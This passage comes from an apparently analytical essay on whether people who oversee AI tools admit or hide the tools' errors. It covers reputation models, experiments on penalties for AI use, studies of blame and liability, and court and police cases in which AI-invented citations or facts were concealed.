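Rearranging gives *c* ≥ 0.28 / 0.48, or about 58 percent. Few employers could find more than half of the errors their staff are trying to hide.

A penalty makes this easier. Suppose that someone caught hiding an error also suffers a loss worth 1 on the same scale, as bad as going from certainly skilled to certainly unskilled. Dismissal might be that bad. Being caught is now worth 0.05 − 1 = −0.95:

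0.25 ≥ −0.95*c* + 0.53(1 − *c*)

The required share falls to 0.28 / 1.48, or about 19 percent.

Both figures are harder to reach than they look, because outsiders have to discover that the overseer knew about the error. If they find only the error, they cannot tell whether she hid it or never noticed it. Among honest overseers, 25 skilled and 75 less skilled people missed an error, so the audience's belief that she is skilled should fall to 0.25. That is the same as after an admission, so in that case she loses nothing by hiding the error. If outsiders could never prove that she knew, hiding errors would benefit her in this example unless they found every one. An employer who wants honest reports therefore needs evidence of who looked at what and when, as well as a way of finding mistakes.

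Larger penalties for hiding information can lead to less disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a 2017 model by Dye in which this can happen when the seller of an asset, who may have private information about its value, has to pay damages for hiding it. The usual explanation is that damages act as insurance. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller has said nothing about it, which makes silence more profitable. The effect depends on the money going to the people the information was hidden from, so it shouldn't apply to an overseer who faces suspension or a fine. It might apply to a consultant whose contract promises refunds for AI errors, if clients with that promise ask fewer questions.

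The same paper discusses a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer (2024) that adds a reputational cost for withholding bad news. In the model, sellers disclose good news and very bad news but hide the news in between. If overseers behave similarly, an AI incident log will include the disasters but omit many of the moderately serious mistakes.

### When skilled overseers find more of their mistakes

The example assumed that skilled overseers are no better than others at noticing their own errors. This is probably wrong, since the knowledge that helps a radiologist avoid a mistake should also help her recognise one. If skilled overseers detect 80 percent of their errors and the others detect 40 percent, the skilled group detects 40 of its 50 errors and the other group 60 of its 150. After an admission, the belief that the overseer is skilled is therefore 40 / 100 = 0.40. If the detection rates are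 90 and 30 percent, each group detects 45 errors, and the belief stays at 0.50.

| Share of errors detected (skilled / others) | Belief after admission | Belief after silence | Belief if outsiders find an error she may not have noticed | Share of hidden errors outsiders must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 80% / 40% | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 24% |
| 90% / 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0% |

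The last column uses the original assumption that being caught hiding an error lowers the belief to 0.05, with no added penalty.

Admitting an error shows both that the overseer made a mistake and that she found it, so it can hurt or help her reputation. In the example, less skilled overseers make three times as many errors as skilled ones. An admission therefore doesn't harm her reputation if skilled overseers are three times as likely to detect their own errors, and it improves her reputation if their advantage is larger. A threefold advantage in detection is a demanding assumption, but even a twofold one cuts the required share of caught errors by more than half.

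The fourth column also changes. When skilled overseers detect most of their errors, an error that somebody else finds hurts an overseer's reputation whether she hid it or missed it, so outsiders no longer need to prove that she knew about it. In the 80/40 case, reporting errors is better for her reputation once outsiders find about 27 percent of unreported errors, even if they can never tell which ones were hidden.

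These results depend on the detection rates the audience assumes, which may be wrong. If skilled overseers find 90 percent of their errors but their manager assumes that everyone finds half, an admission still lowers her opinion to 0.25. She may associate errors with carelessness without considering that careless people also find fewer of them. Telling her how often the best staff report mistakes could make admissions less damaging to an overseer's reputation without any change in the staff.

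How much an admission damages a reputation also depends on the kind of error. If a tool makes a mistake so subtle that 10 percent of skilled overseers and 12 percent of others fall for it, an admission leaves the audience's belief that the overseer is skilled at 0.45, even when both groups are equally good at detecting the mistake afterward. An admission does more damage to a lawyer who filed a brief citing an invented case, because the audience thinks a competent lawyer would have looked up the case.

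### Admitting that one relied on AI

Admitting an error may also reveal that the overseer relied on AI, and the audience may hold that against her as well as the error. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who makes a forecast after seeing an algorithm's forecast, which the manager also sees. Suppose that skilled workers are right 90 percent of the time, the algorithm 80 percent and less skilled workers 70 percent. The firm would do best if less skilled workers followed the algorithm and skilled workers used their own judgement. But then overriding the algorithm would prove that a worker was skilled, so less skilled workers would want to override it too. Weitzner shows that, as a result, less skilled workers will sometimes override the algorithm when they should have followed it.

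In that model, following the algorithm makes a worker look less skilled even before anyone knows whether the forecast was right. A worker who worries about this has a reason to hide the AI's role as well as the error, like the consultant who tells a client that an invented figure was a typing mistake. The model does not cover this case directly, because the manager in it always sees what the algorithm recommended. A worker whose manager can't see the recommendation has the easier option of following the AI and presenting the result as her own.

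The ability to hide failures can also affect which tools people choose. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two projects. One is certain to produce an outcome worth 4, and the other is equally likely to produce 6 or 0, for an average of 3. The observer can't see which project the agent chose. The agent wants the observer to expect a high outcome and sometimes gets early proof of the result.

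Suppose the observer expects the agent to choose the safe project and so assumes a result of 4 when she is silent. If she secretly chooses the risky project and gets early proof of the result, she can show a 6 or hide a 0. If she has a 50 percent chance of getting that proof, the observer's belief will average 4.5, compared with 4 for the safe project. But the observer can work this out too and stops assuming 4. The agent ends up choosing the risky project and averaging 3, so her freedom to hide failures leaves her worse off. A consultant choosing between a dependable method and an AI tool that is sometimes brilliant and sometimes useless might face the same temptation.

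An opponent who can reveal bad results changes this. According to the same paper, the agent becomes too cautious if the opponent is better informed, and chooses efficiently only when the two are equally likely to have evidence. Outside checkers who publicise only failures could therefore discourage people from using AI tools that are worth the risk.

### How far the assumptions hold

Real audiences are less suspicious than Grossman's buyers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one person could disclose information to another or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who withheld more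 tended to expect it to work.

In the worked example, a naive audience makes little difference. If it ignores silence, its belief stays at 0.50 instead of rising to 0.53, which makes hiding slightly less attractive. Naivety does more harm when silence should raise suspicion. Suppose the hospital requires a signed result for every second reading, and everyone complies except those with errors to hide. A sceptical manager treats a blank form as an admission and lowers her belief to 0.25, so the radiologist gains nothing by leaving it blank. A manager who assumes the radiologist was busy keeps her belief at 0.50, so hiding the error still helps the radiologist. The form is also useless if radiologists can safely sign "no error found" when they have found one, so someone has to reread some of the scans.

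The example also covers only one error. An overseer who hides ten errors, each with a 10 percent chance of being caught, has a 65 percent chance of being caught at least once, and earlier concealment can make later honesty harder. A long record makes admitting an error less damaging. If the audience is 99 percent sure that an overseer is skilled, an admission lowers that only to 97 percent. The loss is much larger for people the audience is unsure about, such as new employees, who may also use AI tools most.

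Most people dislike deceiving others, and the model leaves this out. If hiding an error feels as bad to an overseer as losing 0.10 of her reputation, the share of hidden errors that outsiders must catch to deter her falls from 58 to 37 percent. If it feels as bad as losing 0.28, she will admit the error even when nobody could find out. Models that omit this dislike probably overstate how much policing honest professionals need, though a manager can't easily tell which of her staff are honest.

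People may also calculate less than the model assumes. When Dorison and colleagues had 1,589 participants decide whether to stick with a failing investment, being observed had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.05, 95 percent confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32), although anyone who knows that observers trust people who persist should do so more often when watched. The researchers suggest that people may have absorbed others' standards so thoroughly that they apply them even in private. However, the decision concerned a fictitious company, and no participant had an error of their own to hide.

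Finally, the model leaves out the harm an error can do to other people. When a radiologist finds a missed bleed, a patient at home needs treatment, and most doctors would care more about that than about their reputation with the hospital. But she can protect both the patient and her reputation by calling the patient back on a pretext. Harm is a stronger reason to disclose when the overseer can't repair it alone, for example when a nurse has already given the wrong dose and the doctors treating the patient need to know. Harm also makes the error more likely to be discovered, since other people will have a reason to look at the scan if the patient gets worse.

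## What admitting an AI error costs in practice

In the worked example above, which uses invented numbers, an overseer's reputation falls from 0.50 to 0.25 when she admits an error. Real overseers have to guess how much an admission will damage their reputations, and they may guess wrong.

Researchers could measure the cost directly by letting people rely on an AI system, showing them later that one of its outputs was wrong, and seeing whether they told someone whose opinion mattered to them. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. In *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, a 2026 survey of 109 clinicians, managers, lawyers and IT staff at a single Romanian centre, people who knew more about who is liable for AI errors said they were more confident about disclosing them (a correlation of 0.49, or 0.41 after adjusting for their jobs). Knowing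 the rules may give people confidence, or confident people may take more interest in the rules. The survey did not record whether they had ever disclosed an AI error.

The rest of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have mostly studied reactions to AI use and reactions to errors separately.

### Hiding reliance on AI, at a price

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether workers would do worse work to avoid looking dependent on AI. He hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as bear, bottle and truck. Workers chose a category for each image, then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it if it differed from their answer. The instructions correctly stated that the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

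Everyone earned $10. The firm also offered 30 percent of the workers a second session at $20, guided by scores from a human resources specialist. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for two thirds of them, how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew the specialist had been told to score them only on how accurate they would be at the same task, with the same AI help.

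Workers whose reliance on the AI was private switched to its answer on 30.5 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for workers whose reliance was visible. Final accuracy was 79.1 percent in the private group and 76.4 percent in the visible group. The visible group spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate. They were also no better at picking which recommendations to reject. When Almog cancelled a random 14 percent of the switches in the private group's results, that group's benefit from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the visible group.

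In his model, a worker follows the AI's recommendation if

*p* ≤ κ − λ

where *p* is her confidence in her own answer, κ is the chance that the AI is right, and λ is the penalty she expects for relying on it, measured in accuracy. With no penalty, she follows whichever answer is more likely to be right. To see how large the penalty might be, Almog had rehired workers score 20 others, and paid them partly according to how accurate the worker they were matched with turned out to be. They added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 for each percentage point of reliance, so three accepted recommendations cost slightly more than one wrong answer. If λ is 0.36 and κ is 0.85, a worker should follow the AI only when she is less than 49 percent sure of her own answer, instead of whenever she is less than 85 percent sure. The workers didn't go nearly that far. When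 they disagreed with the AI, they switched 56 percent of the time if the specialist could see it and 64 percent if not.

The reputation model in the previous section implies that a good track record makes people worry less about how they look. Almog tested this by telling half of the visible group that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform. This made no detectable difference, and some workers explained that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations. However, a sentence in the instructions is a much weaker reassurance than years of working with the same manager.

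He also asked workers which of their strengths they wanted mentioned in public feedback. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement rose from 11.9 to 25.8 percent when the feedback would also show their AI use. The instructions had just reminded those workers that heavy reliance on AI might worry employers, which weakens this evidence. About 30 percent of them, when asked, wanted the information about their AI use removed, which is perhaps more telling.

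The effect appears even when the observer's opinion doesn't affect pay. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), 220 people did a similar task for a bonus that depended only on accuracy and luck. All of them then joined a short video call with the researcher to find out whether they had won. Half knew that he would also review their AI use and compare it with the average. That half used the AI 4.5 percentage points less, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower, so they reduced their own chance of a bonus to avoid brief, mild embarrassment in front of a stranger.

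Neither experiment involved admitting anything. But both groups hid their reliance on AI even though it mostly improved their work, since the AI was more accurate than they were. An overseer who reports an AI error has to reveal that she relied on the AI when it made her work worse, and she would probably be at least as reluctant to do that.

### How colleagues judge people who use AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and people who used AI were in fact judged that way. In one of the experiments, described by the psychology news site PsyPost, 1,215 participants read about employees who had got help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. They rated the employees with AI help as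 lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups, so the penalty was not simply for needing help. The researchers' earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), reports a hiring task with real incentives, in which participants who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found the same in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, where reviewers of identical code rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower if they believed AI had helped write it. Patients may react similarly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They thought doctors who said they used AI were less warm and less competent, and they were less willing to book an appointment with them.

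Across thirteen experiments, *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trusted those who disclosed their AI use less than those who did not. But trust fell furthest when a third party revealed it, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The reputation model assumes this order. The experiments concern AI use, not AI errors, so they don't show how likely exposure has to be before an overseer should admit an error.

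The penalty depends a good deal on the workplace. The software company Atlassian showed 961 American office workers the same email from a hypothetical colleague, with or without a note that AI had helped. Those who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. But among participants whose own teams celebrated AI use, the impression that the AI user was lazy almost disappeared, and these participants rated the AI user as more efficient.

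A workplace's enthusiasm for AI could make AI errors either easier or harder to report. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), a lecturer said they would not tell colleagues about a failed AI experiment because those colleagues "are in love with AI and won't hear anything bad against it". The lecturer was worried about looking hostile to AI, not about looking lazy. The same worry may explain the findings of a survey of 2,400 executives and employees by Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour because they feared retaliation, while 90 percent of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns. The question covered any harmful output an employee might see, including output that somebody else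 had relied on.

Surveys disagree about how many people hide their use of AI. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports on a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Of the employees, 57 percent said they hid their AI use and presented its output as their own work, and 56 percent said they had made mistakes because of AI. In Atlassian's survey of 1,006 American office workers in spring 2026, nearly 80 percent said they were completely open about their AI use with managers and peers. Habits may have changed between the surveys, the samples come from different countries, and the questions differ. A person can be open about using AI in general and still pass off a particular paragraph as her own, which is what matters if the paragraph turns out to be wrong.

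Some people hide what an AI produced as well as the fact that they used it. A field study published in Harvard Business Review (2026) followed employees in banking, recruitment and biotechnology over several years. They seldom passed on AI outputs unchanged. They reinterpreted, reshaped and sometimes concealed them to protect their credibility with the customers, managers or colleagues they had to convince. An employee who rewords an AI's conclusion and presents it as her own will find it harder to admit an error later, because she would have to explain the rewording as well as the mistake.

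### Blaming the machine

An overseer might lose less by admitting an error if she can blame it on the AI. She can say that she was using an approved tool, that it failed, and that it would have misled anyone. If her listeners accept this, she may lose almost nothing.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that when an automated system fails, the human operator nearest to it usually takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. She called this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

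Doctors seem to expect to be held responsible when a patient is harmed after the use of AI. *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* asked who would be responsible in that situation. About 38 percent of respondents named the clinician alone, and another 48 percent named the clinician along with the hospital, the developer or both. Nobody named the developer alone. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted an identifiable human decision-maker, and physicians accepted accountability even for systems they did not fully control.

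Following an AI's advice also appears to be a weaker excuse than following a person's. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants held decision-makers more responsible when they had followed advice from an AI rather than from another person, although the punishments participants gave did not show the same pattern. The study concerned selfish behaviour, which decision-makers could recognise without help. Observers may be more forgiving when an AI gives wrong information that is hard to check.

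People who supervise AI may nevertheless feel that the machine is to blame. Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment in which more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals reviewed documents that contained errors. The researchers told them that the documents came from an AI tool, a human employee or a named AI "employee". Fortune said that those who thought an AI employee had written the documents caught fewer errors and felt less accountable. But *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the preliminary draft of the study, found no significant effect across the whole sample. The effect appeared only among the 23 percent of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. In this group, managers who thought an AI employee had written the documents assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability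 to themselves and 8 points more to the AI than similar managers who thought a tool had written them. The share of errors they caught was also 7 points lower.

One manager told the researchers that when an AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." A person who believes this has little reason to hide the mistake, but may also have little reason to look for it. If a customer or a court disagrees, the manager may unexpectedly be blamed after admitting the mistake.

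Studies of potential jurors offer the best evidence that the AI's involvement can help. Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 participants a hypothetical case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants judged the radiologist more harshly if an AI system had found the abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* adds that this tendency weakened when participants learned how often the AI was wrong. In Penn State's summary of the result, mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when she agreed with the AI than when she disagreed.

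The radiologist who accepted a low bleeding score and sent her patient home made the same mistake as the tool. If she admits that she missed the bleed, telling a jury about the tool would probably do her more good than harm. But the team's 2026 follow-up suggests that jurors also want to see signs of care. Nearly 75 percent thought that a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once had failed in her duty, compared with 53 percent if she had reviewed it twice. An overseer who accepted the AI's answer without checking it properly would have to admit that too.

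Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested the question with a different kind of decision. A doctor consults the hospital's AI system about the dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, and the treatment harms her. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7. These are the averages for 1,202 American adults:

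| | Doctor accepted the AI's advice | Doctor rejected the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended the standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| AI recommended a nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Participants judged accepting the AI's standard advice clearly more reasonable than rejecting it, but for nonstandard advice the difference was too small to matter. The pattern was broadly similar among 1,358 German adults and among 248 German physicians, the group from which German courts draw their medical experts. People did not think significantly worse of the doctor for following the AI in any of the three samples, although the patient was always harmed.

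This is hard to reconcile with colleagues' view that AI users are lazy, unless the setting matters. The experiment presented the AI as the hospital's own system, which its doctors used routinely. Nobody could accuse the doctor of taking a shortcut, because her employer expected her to consult it. Reif and colleagues' participants judged employees who had got help from AI with no sign that their employer had asked them to. An overseer probably risks less by admitting an error from a tool her employer installed than from one she chose to use herself. The jurors were also judging the doctor's decision, and weren't told whether she had admitted the error or kept quiet about it afterwards.

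### Scientists who correct themselves

Researchers have studied what happens to scientists who admit that their published work is wrong. This evidence is not about AI, but the errors are public and citations roughly measure reputation.

In *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), Lu, Jin and colleagues compared the earlier papers of scientists who had retracted an article with similar papers by other scientists. After a retraction, citations to the earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9 percent a year. No such loss appeared when the scientists had reported the error themselves. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists about a hypothetical researcher whose finding other laboratories had failed to reproduce. The respondents thought better of a researcher who admitted being wrong than of one who did not. They also overestimated how much a failed replication would damage a scientist's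 reputation.

If overseers overestimate the damage in the same way, some of them are hiding errors they could safely report, and telling them so would be an easy remedy. But neither study shows that admitting an error benefits the person who admits it. Retractions that authors request are more often for honest mistakes, while forced retractions are more likely to involve fraud, so readers may be reacting to the offence rather than the confession. In the second study, the failed replication was already known, and the researcher could only choose how to respond. An overseer who finds an AI error that nobody else has noticed could also hide it.

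### Lawyers before the courts

Courts offer the largest collection of real AI errors with known consequences. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court orders about material that AI has made up. In February 2026 it listed 239 cases involving lawyers in the United States. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a later total of 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. The later total also covers people without lawyers, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support, which is harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist.

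In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained how much a lawyer's response to an AI error can matter. In December 2025, the judges listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief signed by the lawyer Heather Hersh, and ordered her to explain them. She answered that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges did not believe her and sent further questions. She then admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs.

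The judges checked the free legal databases Hersh had named and found none of the quotations there. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief, that Hersh had not checked it, and that her answers had been evasive and misleading. The court fined Hersh $2,500. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

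By the definition used here, the case involves concealment only after the court's order, because the judges accepted, at least for the time being, that Hersh first learned of the errors from them. According to their findings, she then misdescribed the source of the errors, like the consultant who calls an invented figure a typing mistake.

It isn't clear how much money Hersh's answers cost her. In 2025 another federal judge had sanctioned her for reckless conduct without fining her, and had warned that similar conduct would probably lead to a fine. The Fifth Circuit has said that an admonition may be enough for a lawyer who made an unintentional mistake, had no earlier offence and had already apologised. Hersh could not have met all three conditions however frank she had been. The $2,500 was also a small part of the damage, because the court published fifteen pages about her honesty.

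Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, looked for the same pattern across 100 recent American cases from Charlotin's database. The seriousness of the original error mattered most, and nearly every highly significant error led to serious consequences. But serious consequences were also considerably more common when lawyers responded to the discovery by giving misleading explanations, blaming others or introducing new errors, and markedly less common when they promptly admitted what had happened.

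This may be partly because a small mistake is easier to admit than a large one. Judges also decide who was candid, and a judge who is already angry about a brief may be quicker to call the lawyer's explanation misleading. Even so, Feldman's result is consistent with the Fifth Circuit's account of its own reasoning, and judges who write at length about candour probably give it some weight.

A lawyer who has been caught should therefore tell the truth. But court cases don't show whether a lawyer who finds her own error will do better by reporting it, because courts see only the errors that come to light. Suppose that 1,000 lawyers each discover an invented citation in a filed brief. 200 tell the court at once and pay an average penalty of $1,000. The other 800 say nothing. Opponents or judges find 80 of their errors, and those 80 lawyers pay an average of $5,000, which works out to $500 for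 each lawyer who said nothing.

Anyone who studied the court records would find 280 cases, and would see correctly that the lawyers who owned up paid a fifth as much as those who were caught. But the 720 lawyers who got away with it are not in the records. Including them, the average cost of silence was:

(80 × $5,000 + 720 × $0) / 800 = $500

In this example, silence costs half as much as admission, even though every court was more lenient toward people who admitted their errors. Admission becomes cheaper only if others find more than 20 percent of the hidden errors. Court records can't show the real percentage, because nobody can count the errors that stayed hidden.

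The selection can also work in the opposite direction. If a lawyer notices a false citation the day after filing, tells the other side and submits a corrected brief, a judge may never write an order about it. Her case, like others with the mildest consequences, would then be missing from a database of court orders. If there are many such cases, court records make admitting an error early look more damaging to the lawyer than it is.

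Hidden errors are also unusually likely to come out in law, because it is possible to check whether a cited case exists and the opposing lawyer has every reason to do so. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) counted more than 1,000 filings with invented citations and notes that when lawyers don't check their citations, the work falls to their opponents, law clerks and judges. Software may soon make checking easier. In the paper's tests, GPT-5, a model from 2025, detected 84.4 percent of the errors that the researchers had planted in legal briefs, though with many false alarms. No opposing lawyer checks a doctor's notes or an analyst's spreadsheet, so the people who write them have much less reason to think that someone else will find the error first.

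## How a concealed error spreads through an organisation

An overseer who says nothing about an AI error today can still report it next week, but she will then have to explain the delay as well as the error. If someone asks her about it in the meantime and she gives a misleading answer, she will have to explain that too. By then her manager may have repeated the answer to a client or a regulator, and she can't correct it without embarrassing him.

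### Why delay makes honesty harder

The worked example in the section on reputation shows how quickly this can change an overseer's best choice. Her reputation was 0.25 if she admitted the error, 0.53 if she hid it successfully and 0.05 if she was caught hiding it. Admitting it was therefore better for her reputation, on average, if outsiders would find at least 58 percent of hidden errors.

Suppose that outsiders will eventually find 70 percent, so she should own up. But she is busy and puts it off for a month. Outsiders find half of the errors they will ever find in that month, and hers is not among them. Of 100 such errors, 35 have now come to light, and outsiders will find another 35 of the remaining 65. Her chance of being caught has fallen to 54 percent. Meanwhile, colleagues will wonder why she waited, so an admission costs more. If a late admission is worth 0.10, coming forward makes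 sense only if:

0.10 ≥ 0.05*c* + 0.53(1 − *c*)

This requires *c* to be at least 90 percent. It was in her interest to be honest on the first day, but a month later it is clearly in her interest to stay silent, although she never decided to hide anything.

The numbers are invented, and delay can also make discovery more likely. If the error is making a patient sicker, other doctors become more likely to look for a cause. The overseer is most likely to get stuck concealing the error when it does no visible harm for a while.

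Some psychologists think people also become more dishonest as they go along. *The slippery slope* (2015), by Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, reports four experiments with several rounds each. People whose opportunities to cheat grew gradually behaved more dishonestly by the end than people who met a large opportunity suddenly. The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people find excuses for a small offence and then reuse them for a slightly larger one. The effect was weaker among participants whom the researchers had first put in a cautious frame of mind. *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (2016), by Garrett and colleagues, reports a similar pattern. Participants advised a partner about how much money was in a jar of coins, and those who gained by misleading the partner did so more and more as the task went on.

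Köbis and colleagues found the opposite in 2017. In four experiments, participants played a game in which they could bribe an official, and they were more likely to pay a large bribe when the chance came suddenly than when they had paid small ones first. People may prefer to do one bad thing rather than a series of them. The task was different from Welsh's, so this was not a replication, but it does mean that dishonesty does not always grow gradually.

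In all of these experiments, participants could be honest in the next round without revealing what they had done in the last one, but someone covering up an error usually can't. If a consultant has told a client that a false figure was a typing error and the client asks to see the draft, she has to stick to her story or admit it was untrue. She may feel just as bad about the second lie as about the first and tell it anyway. So the need to admit the earlier lie is a stronger reason to expect cover-ups to grow than any change in the person's conscience.

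Much of a concealed error's spread through an organisation may come from people who aren't lying. A manager who believes the false account will repeat it with confidence, and his rank makes it more credible. His sincerity also makes the account last longer, because an accomplice who knew it was false might confess.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known early case of invented AI citations involved only two lawyers and lasted less than four months. On 1 March 2023 Peter LoDuca, a New York lawyer, filed a brief for a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight. The brief cited six court opinions that did not exist. LoDuca's colleague Steven Schwartz had written it and got the cases from ChatGPT. Two weeks later the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the opinions, and in April Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them.

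LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming that he was on holiday. Schwartz was the one away, and Castel later found that the lie had concealed Schwartz's role. On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit with what looked like extracts from the opinions. Schwartz had got them from ChatGPT, and LoDuca had not checked them. Schwartz disclosed his use of ChatGPT a month later, after Castel had threatened sanctions, but said that it had supplemented his research. Castel found this misleading because it implied that Schwartz had done other meaningful research.

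In June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean when the airline's lawyers first questioned the cases, or after his orders in April. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the sanctions were for the lawyers' persistence and their "conscious avoidance" of contrary information, not for their first use of ChatGPT. The paper's claim that in every documented case the AI's failure led to a worse human one is too strong, since it also cites *United States v. Cohen*, in which the judge imposed no sanctions because nobody had established bad faith.

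*Mata* is partly a case of concealment, as defined here, and partly one of not wanting to know. Schwartz had searched for one of the cases and failed to find it, but he said he never imagined ChatGPT could make cases up. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were, but asking the source of a doubtful claim to confirm it is not really a check. LoDuca's false claim that he was on holiday is a clearer case of concealment, because he knew it was untrue.

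### A football match that never took place

In September 2025 West Midlands Police began planning for a match on 6 November between Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The result included a match against the London club West Ham that never took place. The manager emailed this information that day to the silver commander, the officer in charge of tactics, who noted it in his plan. On 17 September the manager also told the first meeting of the gold group, which sets the strategy, about the match. The chief constable, Craig Guildford (2026), described these events in a letter to MPs the following January.

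On 16 October Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on the risks of events at sports grounds, decided to exclude Maccabi's fans. After heavy criticism, it agreed to reconsider the decision on 24 October and asked the police for a written report. In that report, the police presented the match as fact, with a date and the name of the competition. Nobody who read the report could have known that the match came from an AI tool.

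The police had an intelligence structure that might have caught the error. In his letter as chief inspector of constabulary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Sir Andy Cooke (2026) found that some of the report's material had not passed through that structure. The officer in charge of intelligence for the operation had played no part in preparing the report.

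#### Two denials

On 1 December Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that West Ham had never played Maccabi. West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the date given in the report. Mann added that if the match had been real, the police should have asked their London colleagues how Maccabi's fans had behaved at it, but nobody had. According to the transcript published by UK Parliament, Guildford gave evidence next. He accepted that the reference was "completely wrong" and said he had been told it came from "social media scraping". When the MP Paul Kohler then suggested that someone had done an AI search and put the result straight into the report, Guildford replied, "No, not at all."

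A week later the committee's chair, Karen Bradley, told the Commons that social media scraping had led the police to cite a match that never happened. She was attacking the police in these remarks, which appear in Parallel Parliament's *Maccabi Tel Aviv FC*, but she had accepted their explanation of the error. However, in a House of Lords debate that month, which appears in Westminster Brief's *West Midlands Police*, one peer said that some people thought AI had generated the match.

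Guildford returned to the committee on 6 January 2026 with a note on the subject and a different explanation. He said an officer had found nothing about earlier matches in the national football policing system and had "basically googled" it. "We do not use AI," he told the MPs, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Bradley asked whether the officer had used Google's AI function, and Guildford said he had been told it was just a Google search. Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who had taken over as gold commander on 17 October, also said AI had not been used.

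Guildford had given Cooke's inspectors the same answer. But they carried out 20 interviews, and another person from the force told them "in clear terms" that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

Guildford wrote to the committee again the following week. In the letter, reprinted in Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026), he said he had learned about Copilot on the afternoon of Friday 9 January, while the force was preparing its response to the inspectorate. He apologised and said his earlier belief had been "honestly held". The letter and Cooke's findings both became public on 14 January. The home secretary told MPs that day that she did not have confidence in Guildford, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026). He stepped down that month and left with almost £60,000, according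 to Wood's *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (2026).

#### Who knew about Copilot

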